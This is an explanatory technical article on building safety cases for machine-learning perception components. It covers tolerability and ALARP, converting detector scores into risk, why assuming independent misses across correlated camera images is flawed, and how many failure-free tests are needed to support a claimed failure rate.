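# Evidence for a machine-learning safety case: performance as risk, design controls and cost-benefit results

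## Safety cases and the evidence they ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers start it during design and keep it up to date until the system leaves service. A regulator, or the person responsible for the system's operation, uses it to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

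A safety case covers only the use and place it names. A driverless vehicle that is safe on a fenced test track may be dangerous on a high street, and its makers would need a new argument before moving it there. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors, also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

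Safety cases were first developed for machines that people had designed part by part. They are a poor fit for a machine-learning component, meaning a trained model together with the surrounding processing that turns its inputs into an output the system uses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing at the consultancy Adelard for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, suggested that a developer might supply performance measures interpreted as risk, possible design controls that qualified people have considered against good practice, and cost-benefit results for each control.

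### Claims, arguments and evidence

A hypothetical driverless vehicle carries supplies around a military base. A trained model, the detector, picks out people on foot in the camera's images, and the vehicle brakes whenever the detector reports one. The makers want to claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe on the base's roads. No single test could settle a claim that broad, so they split it into narrower claims about each part, such as that the detector finds people early enough and that the brakes stop the vehicle in the distance left. "Early enough" is still too vague to test, so they specify that, by day, the detector finds at least 95 per cent of the people within 30 metres. Testers then run the detector on 1,000 daytime images, each with one person in that range, and it finds 970 of the people.

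Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The 95 per cent statement is a claim and the test record is evidence. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Because the record covers 1,000 images and the claim is about people on the base, the makers need a further statement, called a side claim, that the images resemble what the camera will capture there. The side claim also needs evidence, such as a log of where and when the photographer took the images.

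Bloomfield and colleagues use the Claims, Argument, Evidence notation, which permits five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making it more precise, replacing it with a claim about an equivalent object, calculating or proving a value, and attaching evidence. They often omit side claims from their diagrams to save space, but warn that a real case would have to justify them. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published framework for a similar gap, because its writers attached evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

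The evidence must also be trustworthy. The figure of 970 is no use as evidence if the testers ran last year's version of the model. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore pair the claim about what a report shows with a second claim that the report can be trusted. They admit that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". They suggest arguing for trustworthiness once, in a separate part of the case, when many reports rely on the same working methods and record-keeping.

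### Hazards, risks and controls

In the example, harm is an injury to someone on the road. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the vehicle moving towards a person the detector has missed. That person is not hurt yet and may step aside. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so collisions at 40 miles an hour carry a greater risk than collisions at walking pace, even if they happen equally often.

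A control is a measure that removes or detects a cause of a hazard, or limits the harm. For example, a fence keeps people off the road. A monitor checks the detector separately and triggers a safe response. It could stop the vehicle when the picture goes dark. A speed limit makes a collision less severe.

British practice sets two tests for how far the makers must reduce risk. First, the risk must be tolerable, meaning below the level at which the authorities would refuse the activity whatever its benefits. Above that level, the Ministry of Defence requires risk reduction irrespective of cost. Second, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the makers must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ALARP test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment.

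A system can pass the tolerability test and fail the ALARP test, or the reverse. Suppose the risk on the base is already tolerable, but a cheap lamp on the vehicle would halve the number of people the detector misses at dusk. Without the lamp, the risk is not ALARP. A vehicle with every practicable control fitted may still be too dangerous to tolerate, in which case it should not be used.

Both tests call for judgement. UK safety engineers use the term SQEP, suitably qualified and experienced personnel, for people who have shown they are competent for a safety task. The glossary to *Management of health and safety in defence*, which the Ministry of Defence updated in January 2026, defines competence as training, skills, experience and knowledge, together with the ability to apply them. For a trained model, Bloomfield and colleagues want expertise in both risk management and machine learning,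 and they list the shortage of such people as a possible weakness in a case. Contractors and engineers can do the preparatory work, but the ministry allows only the accountable person to make the final judgement that a risk is tolerable and ALARP.

### Defeaters

Safety cases can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Writing doubts into the case is one guard against this. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, which the makers must answer or accept. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial run in which the detector missed 10 of the 60 people it passed. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, the photographer took all 1,000 images in summer, but the vehicle will also run in snow.

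The makers could answer the objection about snow with winter images, or narrow the claim to snow-free days. Narrowing the claim limits what the vehicle may do, so the makers have to explain the limit clearly to the people who own the risk and pass it on to those who use the vehicle, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. Bloomfield and colleagues also outline a method that starts with some confidence in a claim, examines each doubt, and ends with a revised confidence. They regard how to calculate that confidence as a research topic. In many situations the result is a verbal verdict such as "adequate", reached once reviewers judge that no significant doubt remains.

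### Why a trained model strains the method

With ordinary software, an engineer writes a requirement ("stop if the range sensor reads under five metres"), a programmer turns it into code, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to specific lines and tests. With a machine-learning detector, nobody writes down what a person looks like. Developers supply labelled images, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) write in *The Safety of Autonomy* that the objectives "are not directly defined".

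Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the training data as the detailed functional requirements. They compare this to engineers building a model in MATLAB, a technical computing package, and generating the program from it automatically. On this view, a labeller who draws a box that cuts off half a person has written a bad requirement, and a requirement is missing if the data contain nobody in a wheelchair.

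Requirements are also harder to trace. The makers can collect test images of people half hidden behind parked lorries, label them with the related hazard, and show that the detector copes with them. But they can trace a requirement only to the whole network or to a broad set of training data, not to the part of the network that handles half-hidden people. Passing these tests therefore doesn't prove that the detector will cope with new cases. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more tests for each requirement, or with requirements that state more clearly which cases the component can and cannot detect.

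No one can guarantee that a machine-learning system will behave correctly for every input, because the range of possible street scenes is too large to describe formally and a minor change in the input sometimes changes the output a great deal. Mathematical methods can check whether a network's answer holds steady when an image changes slightly, but Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that these methods added limited confidence, and that for autonomous vehicles the risk from such changes was in practice very small. They recommend setting a threshold of acceptable performance as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall in full. The safety argument then has to be based on error rates rather than on showing that a function is correct.

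Researchers disagree about how badly this damages the method. Lee and colleagues hold that AI systems, especially generative models, undermine nearly all the premises of a classical safety case, because developers discover what such a model can do only after training it. McDermid and colleagues think that established safety methods still apply but need supplementing. The second view seems more accurate for a component with one fixed job. The makers of the people detector can say before training starts that it may miss a person or report one who is not there, and they can work out what the vehicle would do in each case. But they cannot show from the design how often each error will happen.

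### The Adelard claim structure

Bloomfield and colleagues published the final version of their report in February 2021. It contains templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, a sensor based on machine learning, and later changes to the system. Each template is an outline argument that a project team fills in and adapts. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind an unmanned vehicle carrying equipment over roads and grass ("not marsh or minefields") and a surveillance drone, both with only passive defences, such as armour plating. They exclude the ethical and legal questions of autonomous weapons, and say that their "rather modest use cases" reflect how hard it is to justify the safety of machine learning at all.

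People from Dstl and the Ministry of Defence joined outside experts at two workshops in the summer of 2020 to look for defeaters in the templates. At publication the team had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle, so the structure is still a considered proposal by practitioners. Lee and colleagues call the templates influential but find their range of claims and evidence too narrow for newer AI systems.

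The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Three claims support it: the safety requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, the system meets them when it enters service, and it continues to meet them afterwards. The evidence list for machine learning falls under the claim about requirements. A requirement might be "miss no more than one person in fifty". Deciding whether that is the right requirement is separate from deciding whether the detector meets it, although the same test results may help with both.

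To be the right requirements, they must be well-defined, complete and valid.

- Well-defined requirements are clear, consistent, feasible and open to checking. "Detect people reliably" fails, since no tester could say when the detector had done it. For a trained model the training data must also pass, with correct labels and examples that represent the place of use.
- A complete set covers every hazard that the analysts have identified, as well as the applicable law, standards and policy. Requirements that deal with people standing up and ignore anyone lying in the road are incomplete.
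- Valid requirements reduce the risk to a level that is both tolerable and ALARP. "Miss no more than one person in five" is perfectly well-defined, and on a busy road it would be invalid.

This sense of "valid" is stronger than the usual one in British defence. Project teams there follow ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the ministry's acquisition safety system. Under it, requirements are valid if thorough analysis produced them and they correspond to the system as built. Bloomfield and colleagues add that meeting the requirements must reduce the risk far enough.

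They accordingly split validity into two claims, that the risk is tolerable and that it is ALARP. They then divide the ALARP claim again, because the makers must identify the potential controls before they can decide which are practicable.

### The evidence for a machine-learning component

Each of the three lowest claims has its own body of evidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues label ER5, ER6 and ER7. ER1 to ER4 belong to the well-defined and complete branches. For a machine-learning component, they list the following evidence:

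| Label | Claim it supports | Evidence to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ER5 | The risk is tolerable | Performance measures; an analysis interpreting performance in terms of risk |
| ER6 | The makers have identified the potential controls | Brainstorming of potential design controls; use of good practice for machine-learning design; SQEP with experience of machine learning and autonomy considering the controls |
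| ER7 | The makers have adopted the practicable controls | Results of a trade-off analysis, showing the improvements gained and the cost of implementing the controls |

For the whole vehicle, the evidence under ER5 looks more familiar: a risk assessment, simulation, and experience from similar projects. A component has no accidents of its own to assess. Its developers have scores, such as 970 people found out of 1,000, but scores don't measure injuries, which is why ER5 includes its second item. Thirty misses in 1,000 images could mean a collision every week or none in a decade, depending on how often people step in front of the vehicle and how many chances the detector has to see each one. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that translating scores into risk may be difficult, on top of the already difficult problem of estimating how reliable ordinary software is.

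ER6 supplies the candidates. For the detector, these might include a monitor, a lower speed limit after dark, or an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. The makers then use ER7 to justify which they adopt and which they leave out. An ensemble might miss fewer people but respond too slowly or cost too much to verify.

The later of the three depend on the earlier ones. ER7 records improvement as a reduction in risk, so a mistake in ER5's conversion from scores to risk undermines both the choice of controls and the claim of tolerability. A control missed under ER6 is left out of the trade-off, however carefully the others are costed. Adopting a control changes how the system behaves, so the makers have to assess the risk again with the control in place, and this later figure has to be tolerable. If the risk is still too high and they can find no practicable control, Bloomfield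 and colleagues suggest adding monitors or human operators, deploying in a limited way to gain confidence, or not deploying at all.

The list specifies what evidence to supply but not how much is enough. It sets no minimum score, number of test images or size for the panel of experts. One team could offer 1,000 images and an afternoon's brainstorming, another a million images and a month of expert review, and both could satisfy every item. Under ASEMS, the size of a safety case should be in proportion to the system's complexity and level of risk, but this doesn't set a specific size. Bloomfield and colleagues call their templates "scaffolding" for the user's own understanding, so each project has to argue that its evidence is sufficient and persuade the accountable person.

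## Turning performance measures into risk

Developers would produce the performance measures in ER5 anyway, because they need scores to choose between models. Interpreting those scores as risk is a separate task that begins with identifying what each score counts.

### What the scores count

To score the people detector on the military base, testers need images with nobody in them as well as the 1,000 that each show a person. Suppose they add 4,000 images of empty road, and the detector reports a person in 80 of them. Each image then falls into one of four groups:

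| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 970 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| Nobody present | 80 false positives | 3,920 true negatives |

A false negative is a miss, and a false positive is a false alarm. Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds, here 970 out of 1,000, or 97 per cent. The false negative rate is the remaining 3 per cent. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, here 970 out of 1,050, or 92 per cent. Testers sometimes also quote accuracy, the share of all images the detector gets right, but it is misleading when the target is rare. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "no" is 99 per cent accurate if the right answer is "yes" in only 1 per cent of cases.

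Developers can trade recall for precision by changing the detector's threshold. The detector gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1 and reports those that score above the threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more people but raises more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall at every threshold. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision for each kind of object, such as people, cars and bicycles. On COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs that developers use to compare detectors, the mean also covers ten standards for how closely the detector's box must match the true one. The match is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the standards run from 50 to 95 per cent.

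The vehicle will run at one threshold, but mAP averages over all of them, so Bloomfield and colleagues consider precision and recall at the chosen threshold more relevant to a safety case. The rule for matching boxes also gives the same score, 50 per cent, to a box twice the size of a person and a box half the size, although the small one might let the vehicle pass much too close.

### What the scores leave out

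None of these numbers is a risk, even when measured perfectly, partly because they are calculated per image. Risk on the base depends on performance per demand, meaning each occasion when the component must work to prevent harm, such as when a person steps into the vehicle's path. A camera that takes ten pictures a second might photograph that person 30 times before the vehicle arrives, and the detector has to find them in enough of those pictures, early enough. A recall of 97 per cent could mean that the detector misses each person briefly, or that it never detects three people in every hundred.

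*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a single missed detection does no harm but 14 in a row lead to a collision. The tracking software, which remembers objects from one image to the next, drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and the crash follows after five more.

The scores also depend on which images the testers chose. If they add 36,000 more images of empty road and the detector raises false alarms at the same rate as before, precision falls from 92 to 55 per cent, even though the detector is unchanged. Recall would also fall if they photographed more people at dusk. The test set can predict performance in service only if it follows the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that a plain failure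 rate treats every test input as equally likely, and that nobody can perfectly describe the true mix of inputs for a task as complex as automated driving. Any measured rate is therefore an approximation to the rate on the road.

Lastly, every error has the same weight. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall exactly as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out. They propose scoring a miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid the object. For an object that stands still, the braking needed is

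$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $d$ the distance to the object and $t$ the reaction time. At 8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a person 20 metres away calls for gentle braking of 1.8 m/s². At 10 metres the figure is 4.2 m/s². For false alarms, they add up the speed the vehicle would lose to an object that isn't there. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have cost 26 kilometres an hour.

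On two public driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. A developer could therefore raise recall substantially by fixing mistakes that would not have hurt anyone.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report how closely several scores followed a simulated vehicle's collision rate, where 1 is a perfect correlation. mAP reached 0.70, while a score that also penalised boxes for leaving part of an object uncovered, or for placing it too far away, reached 0.93. In a separate experiment, they trained a driving model to take more care over the near side of objects, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30 per cent. *EPSM* (2025) weights a missed object by the time left before a collision and by how severe the collision would be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception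 in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines the quality of a detection, the object's relevance and the time taken to detect it into a single value.

These scores are better than recall for choosing between two detectors, but they don't give a number of injuries per year. A correlation of 0.93 is evidence of which detector will lead to fewer crashes, but not of whether crashes with either would be rare enough for the risk to be tolerable. Kaul and colleagues say that their measures are no substitute for tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

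### How close the test is to the road

The same kind of score can support a strong or weak claim, depending on what the testers ran and where. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish between results on generic data, on the specific task, with a monitor or other processing added, and for the whole system. The scores they quote date from 2021 or earlier and don't show how well current detectors perform, but the distinctions still apply.

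Their example of a generic result is YOLOv3, an object detector of the time, which processed at least 20 images a second with a mAP of at least 0.5 on COCO. This is evidence that the software is well made and fast enough, and that developers could retrain it if the requirements changed. The result is unlikely to support claims about how well the detector would detect people on the base, since COCO's photographs were taken elsewhere.

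YOLOv3 detected traffic lights with a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.85. A maker could use the recall figure to claim that the detector identifies the lights in 87 per cent of images that contain them. The maker would need to support this with a side claim that the lights in the test set resemble those on the vehicle's route.

Once developers add processing around the detector, they can measure performance by counting objects instead of images. One traffic-light system detected every red light in its test within 1.6 seconds, from at least 80 metres away. Unlike a recall of 0.87, this result bears directly on whether a vehicle that can stop in less than 80 metres will stop at a red light. Counting objects can also expose a weak component. One pedestrian tracker followed only 41 per cent of people over 20 consecutive images and lost 19 per cent.

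Results for the whole system are the closest to a measure of risk. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, human drivers took over 110 times (called "disengagements") in 1.4 million miles of driving. They suggest that this record could support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles. Counting every takeover as a crash gives roughly the same limit. Conventional cars in the United States crash about twice per million miles, so the record was far too weak to show that the vehicle was as safe as an ordinary car.

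A project will usually have some results of each sort, and Bloomfield and colleagues regard comparing and combining them as a key challenge. A mAP, a recall and a number of takeovers have no common unit, so to combine them the makers need to calculate the harm they imply.

### From errors to harm

The calculation goes through the situations the component will meet. For each one, the makers multiply the probability of the situation by the probability of each output the component might give in it, and by the harm which that output would cause there. Then they add everything up:

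$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{s} P(s) \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\, H(s, o)$$

Here $s$ stands for a situation, $o$ for an output, and $H(s,o)$ for the expected harm when the component gives that output in that situation. The first probability comes from the operational profile, and the second comes from tests in each situation. Estimating the harm requires studying the rest of the vehicle, including its speed and brakes, and the chance that a person steps aside in time.

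Suppose the makers of the vehicle on the base arrive at these figures for a year of driving. The error rates are per occasion and take into account all the images of a person or a stretch of road.

| Situation and error | Occasions a year | Chance of the error | Chance of injury if it happens | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out by day; detector misses them | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.06 |
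| Person steps out at dusk; detector misses them | 20 | 1 in 50 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Road is empty; detector reports a person and the vehicle brakes | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.31 injuries a year, or about one every three years. Dusk accounts for only 9 per cent of the occasions when somebody steps out, but nearly two-thirds of the injuries. A lamp that halved the misses at dusk would prevent 0.10 injuries a year, which is more than a perfect daytime detector would prevent. Pooling day and dusk would give a miss rate of 0.3 per cent, which would not show that the lamp was worth fitting.

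The table leaves out correct outputs, which can also end in injury if the vehicle brakes too late, for example. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes them. In some of its experiments, the driving software fails at a rate of 0.001 when perception has failed, and at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ when perception has detected the hazard correctly and on time. The lower rate still had the greater effect on safety, because perception seldom failed. This finding depends on the values the researchers chose. With the same values, misses would become the larger cause of accidents once they exceeded one in 100 for the 10⁻⁵ rate, or one in 1,000 for the 10⁻⁶ rate. The detector in the table exceeds both thresholds at dusk, when it misses one person in 50.

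The harm column also applies to only one particular vehicle. According to *PEM* (2023), a perception error is critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour, and different driving styles need different qualities of perception. A cautious driver slows down near parked lorries and has time to recover from a late detection. Makers who install the same detector in a faster vehicle have to work out the harm again, even if the test scores haven't changed.

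Engineers often cannot estimate harm this finely. They then set the acceptable failure rate according to how bad the consequences would be, and work back to what the component must achieve. Burton's condition adds up the probabilities, in use, of all the inputs for which the component's output satisfies its safety conditions, and requires the total to reach a set minimum. Engineers account for harm when they choose this minimum, which they can set separately for each safety goal.

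### Working back from an aviation objective

Civil aviation has long used numerical objectives of this kind for hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center, extends them to a neural network, using the example of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. The network checks images from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The full design can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

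He begins with the consequences of a failure. Pilots also look out for the signs, so the alert is an extra layer of protection. An earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues classed its failure as minor. In aviation, a minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, causes passengers discomfort or gives the crew a little more work. Under the guidance, such a failure may have a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

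The network may use only part of that allowance, because other parts of the system can fail too. The earlier assessment used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The full allowance for the assumed four-hour flight would be 4 × 10⁻³, so the network received a tenth of it. The assessment also assumed that an aircraft meets two signs per flight, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai expresses this as a limit per taxi operation, but it is in effect a limit per demand, meaning that the system may fail to confirm at most one sign in 5,000.

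As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The software that follows it confirms the sign if the network detects it in any six or more of them, so the system misses a sign when the network misses it in at least seven.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and assume for the moment that each image is an independent trial, like the toss of a coin. The probability that it misses seven particular images and succeeds in the other five is $p^7(1-p)^5$. There are 792 ways to choose which seven images it misses, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 times as large. Eight, nine, ten, eleven or twelve misses also lose the sign, and adding their probabilities gives

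$$P(\text{sign lost}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

where $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ images out of 12.

If $p$ is 0.1, exactly seven misses contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, exactly eight contribute 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the other terms are tiny. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of what the objective allows. The total reaches the objective when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin and turns it into a testable requirement of at least 0.9 recall on test images.

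The limit depends heavily on the rule for confirming a sign. If the software needed seven detections instead of six, the formula would allow a miss rate of only about 0.08. With five detections, it would allow about 0.17. Requiring fewer detections also lets more false alarms through, but Pai leaves these out by assuming that nothing else in view could pass for a No Entry sign. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

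The derivation connects a safety objective to a number that developers can train towards, and each step can be inspected. It implies that a network missing one image in ten would miss only one sign in 20,000. This improvement, a factor of about 2,000, comes entirely from treating the images as independent.

### Twelve pictures of one sign

The 12 images show the same sign from almost the same place. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² covers about 66 metres. The system must work from a maximum of 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next, a tenth of a second later. The network adds no randomness, because it always produces the same output for the same image.

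Detectors can miss the same object many times in a row. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a real car for about 16 seconds, although the car was almost directly ahead in the vehicle's own lane. The data had ten labelled moments a second, so the detector missed the car about 160 times in a row. Even a detector that missed half of all images would produce such a run only about once in 10⁴⁸ attempts if its misses were independent, which rules out independence for this detector. The episode was less dangerous than it sounds, because both vehicles slowed to a stop and the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 m/s².

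The assumption can also cause errors inside a vehicle's software. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) considers a tracker that estimates the probability that an object is still there after three misses in a row, from a detector that misses 5 per cent of the time. A tracker designed on the assumption that misses are independent calculates a probability of 0.11 and comes close to discarding the object, whereas one that allows for persistent misses calculates 0.875.

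The table below shows the effect of clustered misses for the No Entry signs. In every row, the network misses one image in ten on average, so its recall is exactly the 0.9 that Pai requires.

| How the misses fall | Signs lost | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at a rate of 0.1 for every sign | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| Independently, but at 0.2 for one sign in ten and about 0.09 for the others | 1 in 2,400 | 2 times |
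| All 12 images for one sign in 1,000; independently for the others | 1 in 950 | 5 times |
| All 12 images for one sign in 100; independently for the others | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| All 12 images for one sign in ten; none for the others | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

The bottom row shows the case in which all 12 images fail together. Taking 12 pictures is then no better than taking one, and the system loses signs at 500 times the permitted rate. A much milder case also breaks the objective. If the network cannot detect one sign in 1,000 in any image, perhaps because of a faded surface or an unusual mounting, those signs alone bring losses to five times the permitted rate. They add so little to the average miss rate that a tester who looked only at recall would almost certainly not notice them.

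In the second row, the images of each sign are independent, but a tenth of the signs are harder to see, as they might be in rain. The system still fails to meet the objective. Doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes losing a sign nearly 80 times as likely, so a few bad conditions outweigh many good ones. An average over all weather conditions hides this, just as the pooled figure for day and dusk did on the base.

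Assuming independence inflates other estimates in the same way, including the claim that five sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, reach 0.991 by majority vote. Bloomfield and colleagues would want evidence that the sensors fail independently to support that claim.

### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai concedes that the images are a correlated series and so do not meet the independence condition, but he keeps the formula. He argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", since he derived them from it. He also argues that he uses the formula only to set the requirements, and that testers must verify the finished component on real, correlated data.

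The argument from construction doesn't work for the limit on single images. That limit is derived with the binomial formula, so meeting it ensures the objective only if misses behave as the formula assumes. In every row of the table except the first, the network meets the limit of 0.1 but the system fails to meet the objective. Pai also argues that, because random failure lies between perfect behaviour and constant failure, a component that does at least as well as the requirements will meet the objective. But a component can match the required average with its misses clustered together, and it then misses more signs than one that fails at random.

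His distinction between setting a requirement and verifying it is much stronger. The first of his ten requirements comes straight from the safety assessment and needs no formula: the probability of failing to detect a sign must be less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Testers can check this by filming many approaches to real signs, running the complete component on each sequence, and counting the signs it fails to confirm. They would include signs in rain, at dusk and against the sun, in the proportions that aircraft meet them. Each approach counts as one result, however many images it contains. If the component passes a large enough test, the images need not be independent, because the results already include the effect of misses clustering.

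The safety claim therefore has to rest on the requirement for whole signs. The limit of 0.1 is useful as a design target because it gives developers a rough idea of how good the network must be before the longer and more expensive test is worth running. A network that misses far more than one image in ten is unlikely to pass that test. Pai also estimates how many test samples the recall figure would need, but he again assumes the samples are independent, and 12 frames of the same sign are not.

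A safety case must make the same distinction when it presents ER5 as evidence that the requirements are valid. A component could meet a limit of 0.1 misses per image and still lose one sign in ten, so the limit is not a valid requirement by itself, however carefully the testers verify it. If the makers present a recall of 0.9 and the binomial sum as their interpretation of performance as risk, a reviewer already has a defeater, which the makers would have to answer with results from real sequences.

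### Targets that allow for clustered misses

Some methods build the clustering of errors into the target. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety cases about perception, has developers start with the hazardous sequence of errors and list the patterns of error in single images that could produce it. They then set an upper bound on the probability of the sequence in terms of the probabilities of those patterns, and repeat this for each condition that makes perception harder. If rain disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, they may treat the errors as independent and multiply their probabilities. They may not do this if the car's reflective surface causes the errors, since the surface will be just as reflective in the next image. The developers of the aircraft system could likewise set separate bounds for low sun and faded signs. The method relies on developers identifying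 the right conditions.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the detector as a Markov chain that switches between working and failing states at fixed rates. In this model, a detector that has just failed is likely to fail again, which is more realistic than treating failures as independent from one image to the next. But the designers have to know the switching rates beforehand, and the rates may change with weather, traffic and light.

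A simpler option is to account for clustering in the requirement itself. Burton notes that a requirement can limit the number of consecutive errors or specify that errors be spread evenly across classes of input. For the vehicle whose tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses, a limit on consecutive misses would address the hazard directly, unlike an average miss rate.

It is also possible to do without any assumption about how errors are related. The probability that at least one of several errors happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether they tend to occur together or not. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating*, apply this to a robot that measures manufactured parts and decides whether they pass. The robot can pass a bad part only if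 it leaves out a required measurement, measures the wrong face, or judges a faulty feature to be sound. The probability of a false pass is therefore at most

$$\gamma + F\delta + R\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability of leaving out a measurement, $\delta$ the highest probability of accepting the wrong face for any of the $F$ faces involved, and $\alpha$ the highest probability of misjudging any of the $R$ requirements.

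Engineers can estimate each term of the sum in a separate experiment and see which one needs work. In 25 trials the robot had turned the wrong face towards the sensor, and without a check the system accepted all 25. Adding a check that compared the camera's view with the specification reduced that to two, and the system still accepted 14 of the 15 correct faces. Chen and colleagues describe the sum as a risk that others can audit, but they don't call it a guarantee for every use.

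Such a bound can be very loose. In another test, on the more complex parts, the same robot matched faces wrongly and accepted the result in 3.6 per cent of trials. If $\delta$ were about that size, the bound for a job involving two faces would be above 7 per cent before adding the other terms, even if the true rate of false passes were much lower.

A similar bound applies to the No Entry signs. A network that misses one image in ten makes 1.2 misses per sign on average. Losing a sign takes at least seven misses, so the system cannot lose more than 1.2 ÷ 7 of the signs, or 17 per cent, however the misses are distributed. The worst case is a network that misses exactly seven images of each sign it loses and no images of the other signs. If all 12 images failed together, the system would lose fewer signs, because misses beyond the seventh do no further harm. The bound guarantees the objective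 only if the network misses no more than about one image in 8,600, a limit more than 800 times as strict as Pai's. Makers who can't reach that rate need evidence of how the misses cluster, which more pictures of the same few signs won't provide.

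## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

The detector on the military base missed 30 of the 1,000 people in its test images, a measured miss rate of 3 per cent. Its true miss rate is the share it would miss over unlimited driving on the base, which nobody can observe directly. The two rates differ partly by chance, because another test set of the same size from the same source would contain slightly more or fewer hard cases. If the true rate were exactly 3 per cent, most such sets would produce between 20 and 40 misses. The measured rate can also mislead because the test images differ from what the camera records in service. Adding images from the same source reduces the effect of chance, but it does not account for conditions missing from that source, such as snow when all the photographs were taken in summer.

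Testers allow for chance by quoting an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. Thirty misses in 1,000 give a limit of about 4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The test therefore supports the makers' claim that the detector misses no more than 5 per cent, provided the images resemble the base.

### Tests without failures

The safety objective for Pai's airport-sign detector allows one missed sign in 5,000, so most tests of a practical size would produce few misses or none. When failures are this rare, testers instead work out how many trials without a failure they need to support the claimed rate.

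Let $p$ be the highest acceptable failure rate, and assume that demands are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. A component that fails at exactly this rate gets through one demand with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ demands with probability $(1-p)^n$. A worse component is even less likely to get through them all. For a confidence of $C$, the testers choose $n$ so that this probability is only $1-C$:

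$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $C = 0.95$, the top of the fraction is −2.9957 and the bottom is −0.00020002, so the test needs 14,978 failure-free approaches to a sign, or about 15,000. At this confidence, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same number.

The 95 per cent means that a component that fails more often than one time in 5,000 would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the component is good enough.

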